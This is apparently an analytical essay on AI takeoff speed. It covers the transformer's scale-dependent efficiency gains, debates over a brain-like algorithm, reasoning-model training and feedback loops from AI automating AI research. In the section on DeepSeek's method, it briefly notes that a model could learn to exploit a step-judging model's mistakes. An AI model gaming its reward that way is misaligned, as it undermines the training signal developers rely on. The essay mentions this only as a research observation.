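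Researchers rely on small tests anyway because they cost far less. At Karpathy's price of about $24 an hour for eight chips, an 80-second run costs around 50 cents. A trial at one-hundredth the cost of a $500 million training run costs $5 million, enough for nine million speedruns. An AI laboratory can let agents try ten thousand optimizers on a small model, but it can afford to test only a few on a large one. This compute bottleneck is much tighter for methods whose value changes with scale.

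### Judging ideas without running them

AI could loosen this limit if it learned to predict which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from published papers. Given a research goal and two methods, a model had to predict which method had scored better on a set of benchmarks, a task where random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

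Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs with known results and gave it the same search tool. On 1,585 new pairs, it chose correctly 77 percent of the time. On language-processing research, 25 human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for the trained system.

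The experts' score supports Wentworth's view that people find it hard to recognise a good idea, at least from a short description. Researchers who can discuss an idea and run a small test first would probably do better. The system's score fell to 63.6 percent on unpublished ideas, some of which came from an AI system. Judging unpublished ideas is closer to how a laboratory would use the system.

Moderate accuracy could still save a lot of money. In the earlier example of $1 million trials, one idea in 20 succeeded, so a success worth $10 million cost $20 million to find. Suppose a judge is right about 77 percent of good ideas and 77 percent of bad ones. Of 1,000 ideas, it approves about 38 of the 50 good ones and 219 of the 950 bad ones. The cost per success falls to $6.7 million, so the trials now pay. At 63.6 percent accuracy, a success costs $11.9 million and they still don't. (This is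 only a rough guide, since picking the better of two ideas differs from judging one by itself.)

A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models with suitable training can match or beat leading ones at this task. Its authors propose using the small models to guide AI agents towards promising ideas, but have not yet measured how much this would help.

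Both papers relied on published results, which mostly come from experiments that a university could afford. Predicting that Muon will beat AdamW on a small model is different from predicting how much of its advantage will remain at a trillion parameters. A laboratory could train a judge on its own unpublished experiments, but few of those are full-scale because it can't afford to repeat runs of that size.

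## The transformer: one idea behind most of the measured gain

Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as models got larger, but the transformer's lead over the design it replaced grew with compute. The transformer alone may account for most of the algorithmic progress that researchers have measured in language models.

The best-known measurement comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared the results of hundreds of models. They estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

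### Small gains that don't add up

The researchers, most of them at MIT, started with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. They chose such an easy target because every version had to reach it.

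| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main calculation, not after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of the simplest optimizer | 1.67x |
| A newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44x |
| A newer formula for the network's artificial neurons | 1.17x |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05x |

The gains also overlapped. Four kinds of change would have made the model 3.55 times as efficient if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they made it only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage.

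This weakens forecasts that multiply many small improvements. If a set of fixes that appeared to give a 1,000-fold gain shrank in the same proportion, it would give less than 5-fold. The amount of shrinkage is uncertain, however. Under a different method of comparing the training runs, the four changes gave 2.7x, and the same set of fixes would then give about 220-fold. Savings in unrelated programs might not overlap at all.

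Switching from the older design to a fully modern transformer gave a 7.9x gain at this loss. Other studies suggest another 2x from mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3x from better training text and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together, these gains multiply to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why the transformer's lead grows

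The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one token at a time and has to fit what it retains into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million to see how each design improved with compute.

No model can predict text perfectly, so the researchers assumed that the loss can't fall below about 1.9. The part above 1.9 shrank in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The difference between these exponents looks small, but its effect is large. To get from a loss of 5.3 to 4.4, a model must reduce the part above 1.9 from 3.4 to 2.5. This takes

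(3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1/0.093) = 27 times the compute for a transformer, and

(3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1/0.067) = 98 times the compute for an LSTM.

From the first loss to the second, the compute the LSTM needs grows by a factor 3.6 times as large as the transformer's, so the transformer's lead grows from 7.9x to 29x. The lead roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 77x at 2017 training budgets. At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, they get 352x, even for an early transformer whose developers divide its compute badly.

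They call such improvements *scale-dependent*, meaning that the gain changes with the compute used. Most of the other changes they tested were not scale-dependent. A transformer with older components and one with the simplest optimizer each improved with compute almost as fast as a modern transformer.

The other scale-dependent change was a better way to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With 100 times the compute, a developer following this advice would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 10 times each. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the mistake reduces the compute needed by about 20 percent at 10²⁰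 operations and by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget.

Their reconstruction of the whole gain at 2023 budgets looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Four newer transformer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | 3,360x | 100% |

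The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Better data, better tokenization, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

### A jump that took years to arrive

The transformer, a single design, supplied 72 percent of a decade's progress, which is the kind of result someone who expects jumps would hope to find. The changes in the third row of the table gave a 2.6x gain in about six years, or 17 percent a year. At that pace, the transformer's 77-fold lead in 2017 would have taken 27 years to achieve. At the faster pace of 3x a year, which includes the transformer's own contribution, it would have taken about four years.

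But developers couldn't get the whole gain in 2017. The transformer's lead over LSTMs grew only because they kept buying more compute, with the compute budgets of notable models rising about 4.1-fold a year. Part of what looks like a steady stream of inventions is therefore the transformer becoming more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same algorithms. The series seems to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

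For a developer with a small, fixed budget, progress was much slower. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the period may have been only 20x, less than the 32x that chips would gain in ten years under Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison at 10¹⁸ operations, using an earlier version of the paper with somewhat different figures. In that comparison, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with rising budgets and about every 13 months with a fixed budget. Nearly all the progress at the fixed budget still came from the transformer.

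This makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely, since compute would stay fixed. But the delay also depended on how small training budgets were in 2017. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, its first users would have gained at least 352x immediately. The next idea of this kind would start with budgets far larger than those of 2023, so it could cause a much sharper jump.

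Large budgets also make such ideas harder to miss. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, since it might still be 100 times as efficient, rather than 1,000 times. Researchers would probably have noticed the transformer before its full gain had built up.

A good idea can look bad in small experiments. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the transformer at 10¹⁶ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It matches the transformer at 10¹⁷ operations and is 32 times as efficient at 10²². A laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁶ would reject it. AI systems that search for ideas on small models could make the same mistake thousands of times.

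Testing at several sizes would reveal the trend, and this can take little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. But trends in small models can also mislead. Kaplan's recommendation was based on experiments that were too small and calculations that left out some of the parameters.

Nobody published the correction for two years, although any laboratory that followed the advice was wasting money. This supports Wentworth's view that even well-funded developers overlook valuable improvements. However, the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. The 3.7x gain is also only a little over a year of progress at 3x a year, and it isn't clear how many developers had followed the advice.

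### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest transformer in the experiments had a quarter as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, and the 2023 compute budget is roughly 100,000 times that of the largest runs. Small errors in the exponents therefore greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain, so that conclusion is more certain than the 3,360x estimate.

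The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone did the same for the older design. Better settings might narrow the gap. The flat 2x gain assigned to mixture-of-experts, however, may be too low. Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² operations and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute.

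But progress at small scale is sometimes fast. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Growing budgets can't have inflated this figure, because the target stayed the same.

The reconstruction also covers only pre-training. It counts operations, so it leaves out techniques that save time rather than operations, such as FlashAttention. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues, from experience and without detailed evidence, that data explains a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress.

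### The brain as evidence for a better algorithm

If one design could make LSTMs obsolete, another might do the same to transformers. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually discover a very different learning algorithm that will.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. It must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. It is also very general, since humans invented farming, science and spacecraft with one brain design that didn't evolve for any of them.

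Neuroscientists don't agree on how the cortex works, and nobody can reproduce its abilities in a computer. Byrnes takes this as proof that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He also argues that, because LSTMs and transformers have different curves, a new algorithm's needs shouldn't be judged by those of today's models.

Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². At one commenter's quoted price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, the training run would cost around $13,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

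Byrnes expects very little warning. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go without human games. Byrnes therefore thinks it would look unimpressive until it was almost finished. Once the system is clearly relevant, he expects reaching superintelligence to take no more than about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. He tentatively puts the new algorithm 5 to 25 years away.

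### Why it might still come gradually

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under the post with Christiano's argument that a weaker version comes first. An early, inefficient form of the algorithm might need 1,000 times the compute, but companies with huge data centres could still run it. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make it useful sooner.

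Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff requires some obstacle that takes a long time to remove. The obstacle would have to let the system do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests the algorithm's inefficiency, which he thinks people would reduce step by step. He notes that a simple idea can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to work it out.

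Another commenter used the brain as evidence against Byrnes. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many separate improvements, perhaps 20. Researchers who found only some of them should get a weaker but working system. A third commenter pointed out that people who copy a finished machine may not build it in the order its inventors did. If someone takes apart a modern steam engine and copies it piece by piece, the copy may not work at all until the last piece is in place.

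The history of AI designs since 2017 also somewhat weakens Byrnes's argument. One critic listed several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, that match it without clearly beating it, and concluded that most progress comes from scale. Someone else replied that these designs may share a limitation of the whole approach, which a truly different algorithm would avoid. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that the next approach will still use neural networks and probably deep learning. If that is right, much of today's expertise and equipment would carry over, and large companies would be well placed to notice an early version of the new approach.

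The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but it gives us much less evidence about how many steps lead to it or whether the early steps would be useful. A sudden takeoff depends on both.

### One missing idea or many small fixes

Byrnes and Wentworth both expect better software to cause a jump, but Byrnes doesn't think today's methods have many easy improvements left. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that people who stick with one machine-learning method quickly get close to the best it can do. He loosely associates this opinion with Christiano.

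Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports him. He estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have contributed less than 10x since 2018. He relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues for this estimate, and says he has never trained a language model himself.

He then draws the opposite conclusion from Christiano's premise that people quickly exhaust the gains in any method. If they do, a small team that finds the right algorithm could bring it near its limit within months. If the algorithm needed thousands of small fixes, it would improve over years, and other people would see it coming. So a large stock of small fixes could make Byrnes's takeoff smoother, whereas Wentworth's jump depends on such a stock.

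| | Many small fixes | One missing algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gain is | In existing programs and training methods | In a method that nobody has worked out |
| What people lack | Time, or a reason to look | The right idea |
| How thousands of AI researchers would help | By dividing up the work | Perhaps little, if they share the same blind spot |
| Best evidence | Slow programs, and the first months of the NanoGPT speedrun | The transformer and the human brain |

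Wentworth's estimate of several orders of magnitude excludes new paradigms, so the transformer is poor evidence for it. Without the switch from LSTMs, the other reconstructed gains multiply to about 10x. Even if small fixes account for the whole missing factor of 6.5, the total is only about 63x in eleven years. AI systems might find more than people did in those years, but past progress in pre-training is little evidence that small improvements could add up to a thousandfold gain.

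Byrnes and Wentworth also disagree about the order of events. Byrnes thinks people will probably find the decisive algorithm themselves, with language models as useful tools, and that AI will become excellent at research only as a result. In that case, the main jump would be over before AI systems started looking for improvements people had missed.

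## Reasoning models: a new training method that raised scores quickly

The transformer took years to produce most of its gain, but a newer method raised scores within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The full version, o1, followed in December. The method is a good recent test of how much one new idea can improve the best models. However, people devised it, so its success doesn't show that AI systems can find such ideas.

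### Learning from checked answers

OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek began with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had learned only to predict text. Its engineers collected problems with known answers and told the model to write out its working, then its answer. Training repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to one problem.
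2. An automatic checker marks them. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. It doesn't mark the working.
3. The training program compares each solution's mark with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

This is a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and get a mark of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The program subtracts the average from each mark and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong solution gets −0.58. If only one solution is correct, its weight is +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect.

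The checker also rewarded the required layout, but nothing else. DeepSeek gave this model, R1-Zero, no human examples of good reasoning, but its average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training. It put the cost of all this at $294,000, about 5 percent of the $5.6 million it had given for V3. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include a higher estimate, in which R1 took 18 percent more compute than V3, but by either estimate the new stage was small compared with V3's training.

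### Why it hadn't worked earlier

If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same mark, and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in six tries will succeed at least once in 95 percent of groups of 16, while one that solves it once in 10,000 tries will do so in only 0.16 percent. The method therefore needs a model that is already fairly good.

DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. A laboratory that tested the method only on small models would have rejected it.

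Researchers had also tried more complicated methods, such as training a second model to judge each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried this too, but found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct. The model being trained could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, whereas a simple check of the final answer was harder to exploit.

A shortage of compute doesn't fully explain the delay. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about six times as much compute to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, as DeepSeek used for V3. But GPT-4 was weaker than V3, and it isn't clear that the same recipe would have worked on it. If so, a large gain that took little compute was available for about 18 months before anyone released a model that used it, as Wentworth would expect.

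### The size of the jump

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130.0 in June 2024. In September, o1-preview scored 135.8, and in December o1 scored 142.7. That is a rise of 12.7 points in half a year. If the earlier gain was 6.4 points a year, AI Impacts' method makes it a jump of

12.7 ÷ 6.4 − 0.5 = 1.5 years.

The result depends heavily on the earlier rate, and the index offers several reasonable choices.

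| Earlier rate | Points a year | Jump to o1-preview | Jump to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI's trend for all leading models, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |

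The second row is probably the fairest, because it covers two years and uses more than two models. The first row depends on GPT-4's score, which Epoch AI can place only between 120.8 and 130.1, so the rate before reasoning models could have been anything from zero to 7.3 points a year.

In October 2024 Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model but scored 134.3, only 1.5 points below o1-preview. Some of the rise since June was therefore ordinary progress, and o1 is much better evidence of a jump than o1-preview is.

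These calculations use the index as it stood on 1 September 2026. In November, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which it says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new model can change individual scores, but each one-point change in o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifts the 1.5-year result by only about two months.

No plausible revision would bring the jump near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At 6.4 points a year, o1 would have had to score about 197 to reach it. Even at the slowest rate in the table, it would have had to score about 161, close to what the best models scored in mid-2026.

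Converting points into years also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI designed the scale to be linear in this sense. *General capability* compares the index to IQ and objects that its intervals depend on modelling assumptions.

The jump is even harder to measure in algorithmic efficiency, the subject of Wentworth's forecast. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took similar amounts of compute to train, by Epoch AI's estimates, so better software probably produced most of the progress between them. If software improves 3x a year, a 1.5-year jump equals about a fivefold gain, and at 10x a year, about a 30-fold gain. The 3.7-year figure would give between 60-fold and 5,000-fold. The top of that range would be large enough to meet Wentworth's forecast, but it combines the slowest earlier rate with a fast estimate of software progress. It also leaves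 out the extra compute a reasoning model uses every time it writes a long answer.

### One step or a faster pace

To check whether progress had sped up for longer than those few months, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the index's record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises on 8 April 2024 from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, because only 17 models set records. Epoch AI didn't compare this fit with a smoothly accelerating curve, and its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

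The acceleration appears to begin in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so something else may have started it. But the method may also have placed the date too early. Epoch AI required the two trend lines to meet, so they can't show a sudden jump in scores. A jump in September would instead make the second line steeper and move the point where they meet to an earlier date.

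Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. On three of four measures, including the index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data are consistent with a sudden step but don't prove there was one.

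On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood 4.7 points above its line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. From then on, the reasoning line rose by about 14 points a year instead of 6. After seven months, the extra growth had added more points than the initial gap. This fits Grace's observation that jumps in technology often come with a new rate of progress.

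The faster pace could still be temporary, because it may have depended on a few years in which laboratories could enlarge the reinforcement learning stage at little cost. That stage was at first a small part of training. In Epoch AI's estimate for R1, making it ten times as large would multiply the compute for the whole training process by 2.4, and making it 100 times as large would multiply that compute by 16. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another million-fold increase would make training about a million times as expensive, which nobody can afford.

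The slowdown hadn't appeared by mid-2026, when the index was still rising at the faster rate. This doesn't settle the question, because laboratories were also buying more chips and using better AI systems in their research. Epoch AI points out that several changes came within months of each other even in 2024, including longer answers and heavier use of reinforcement learning, and its data can't separate their effects.

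OpenAI's lead was short. R1 beat o1-preview's score about four months after o1-preview's release, although OpenAI had kept its method secret. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 three and a half months after o1's release. Rivals copied the idea as quickly as Christiano would expect, so no company built up years of gains alone.

### How far the gains spread

The method needs answers that a computer can mark, and this shows in DeepSeek's published scores for V3 and R1.

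| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, with an AI judge) | 70.0% | 87.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
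| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The largest gains were in contest mathematics and short programming problems. If anything, the table understates the method's effect, because the finished V3 had already learned from solutions written by an early reasoning model. R1 also gained a lot on open-ended requests, but DeepSeek had trained it on such requests too, with another model as the judge, so this gain doesn't show that training on mathematics improves performance on everything else.

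Real software has automatic tests too, but R1 gained only seven points on software tasks. DeepSeek explained that these tests take a long time to run, so it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The method only works well when answers can be checked quickly, because training requires an enormous number of attempts.

METR's results also suggest that longer tasks gained less. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Epoch AI, when the index began, a rise of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3, which implied a horizon about 2.5 times as long, but the measured horizon was only 1.5 times as long, at 27 minutes against 18. Similarly, o1's score implied a horizon almost six times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but METR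 measured 39 minutes against 19. The uncertainty is large, and the ranges for each pair overlap.

Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, but warns that all three focus on programming and mathematics, so abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration even though it consists of machine-learning problems that a program can score, so easy checking can't be the whole explanation. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

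In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Wiblin recalls that by October 2025 reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had first hoped. Two months later, many programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects alone. Wiblin knows of no new idea behind the improvement and credits more compute, data and reinforcement learning. He reports that the amount of feedback available in a field seems to be the best single predictor of how fast AI improves there. But companies also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, because it earns money and helps with their own research, and this too would predict that coding improves fastest.

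In November 2026, there was still a gap between models' test scores and their performance on ordinary work. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

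## AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026: has automation produced a jump?

People devised the first reasoning models, but by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. This provides some direct evidence about what happens when AI takes over AI research. Wentworth expects efficiency to leap soon after AI can develop numerical algorithms without help and better than people can. Christiano expects weaker systems to speed up research earlier and gradually.

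### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but these systems can't yet design and build their own successors. Chan and colleagues list two of Anthropic's measures. AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

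The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work people have handed over to it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite Anthropic's report that each engineer added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer used to add 100 lines a day and now adds 800, of which AI writes 80 percent, the engineer still writes 160, more than before, so AI has added code without replacing any of the engineer's own.

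The 26 percent figure is closer to what Wentworth has in mind, because it counts whole pieces of work. But it also depends on how Anthropic divides work into pieces and on what it regards as high-level supervision.

OpenAI uses different measures. According to Fortune (2026), the company announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it hopes to have an automated researcher that can choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

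OpenAI also said that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures effort, not results. If an agent's workday produced as much as a person's, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 4.1 times its human research staff. If it produced a tenth as much, the figure would be 1.3 times.

Both companies calculated these figures from their own records and by their own definitions, so the two sets aren't comparable. The figures show a rapid change in how the companies work, but not how much faster AI is improving as a result, partly because people still have to check what the AI systems produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

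### From faster engineering to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) tries to estimate how much AI tools speed up AI progress. He guesses that the tools made engineers at leading companies about 1.4 times as productive at the start of 2026, and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the beginning of April. He thinks overall AI progress sped up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

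The second number is smaller because engineering is only part of research work, and research also needs compute for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If algorithms account for 70 percent, an overall speed-up of 1.175 times means that algorithms improve 25 percent faster. Algorithms that used to become three times as efficient each year would then become about four times as efficient, which few people would call a jump.

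Researchers often report much larger gains. Greenblatt thinks this is because they consider how long their present work would take without AI, which he guesses might be 3 to 20 times as long. But they have changed what they work on. Suppose a programmer builds ten charts in a day with AI and would have needed two weeks to build them without it. Without AI, the programmer would have made one chart and spent the rest of the day on something more useful. Greenblatt instead asks how much faster people would have to work to make up for losing their AI tools.

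He wrote this just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, according to that model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks. In a METR survey published in May, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues find such numbers hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

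### When the feedback would sustain itself

AI can help researchers a great deal without causing explosive progress. Cunningham and eight other economists ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

Their main feedback loop has three links. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to the laboratory's research effort, and the extra effort leads to better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The acceleration sustains itself if

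return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is *r* in the growth equation. Chan and colleagues applied *r* to a future in which AI does all the research, so research effort grows as fast as efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues ask how far today's laboratories are from that point.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the laboratories' staff and experimental compute. At that value, a laboratory has to double its research effort every time efficiency doubles just to maintain its pace.

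They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among past models, those trained with twice the compute scored about 4.5 points higher, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. For AI alone to maintain the pace, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double the laboratory's research effort, so each point must add about 15 percent (nearer 17 percent with compounding). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

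The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest link to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from two points in time. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If research effort rose fourfold in between, as the staff survey suggests, each point added about 9 percent, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

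They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The table shows how much depends on this figure. A value above 1 means the feedback sustains itself.

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Strength of the loop if software improves 3x a year | Strength if it improves 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.11 | 0.22 |
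| 1.6x | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12x | 1.01 | 2.12 |

The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the model used here, that corresponds to a rise in research effort of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times. Naam accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

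The last column uses Ho's guess that AI software improves 10x a year. Combined with the fourfold survey figure, that would already make the feedback strong enough to pass the threshold. Both numbers may well be too high, but they make the finding that laboratories are below the threshold less secure. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is below 1 and the feedback is weaker.

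An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If Anthropic's researchers got the whole fourfold increase from the last eight points, each of those points added 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

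### Short bursts where checking is cheap

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others, causing what they call *growth spurts*. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

A spurt ends when the easy part has little room left to improve or the other parts limit overall progress. Suppose running the best current method costs $100 million, half for calculations that AI can improve and half for those it can't. If AI halves the cost of the improvable calculations every month, the total falls to $75 million after one month and $62.5 million after two, but never below $50 million. Someone who saw only the first month might forecast explosive progress.

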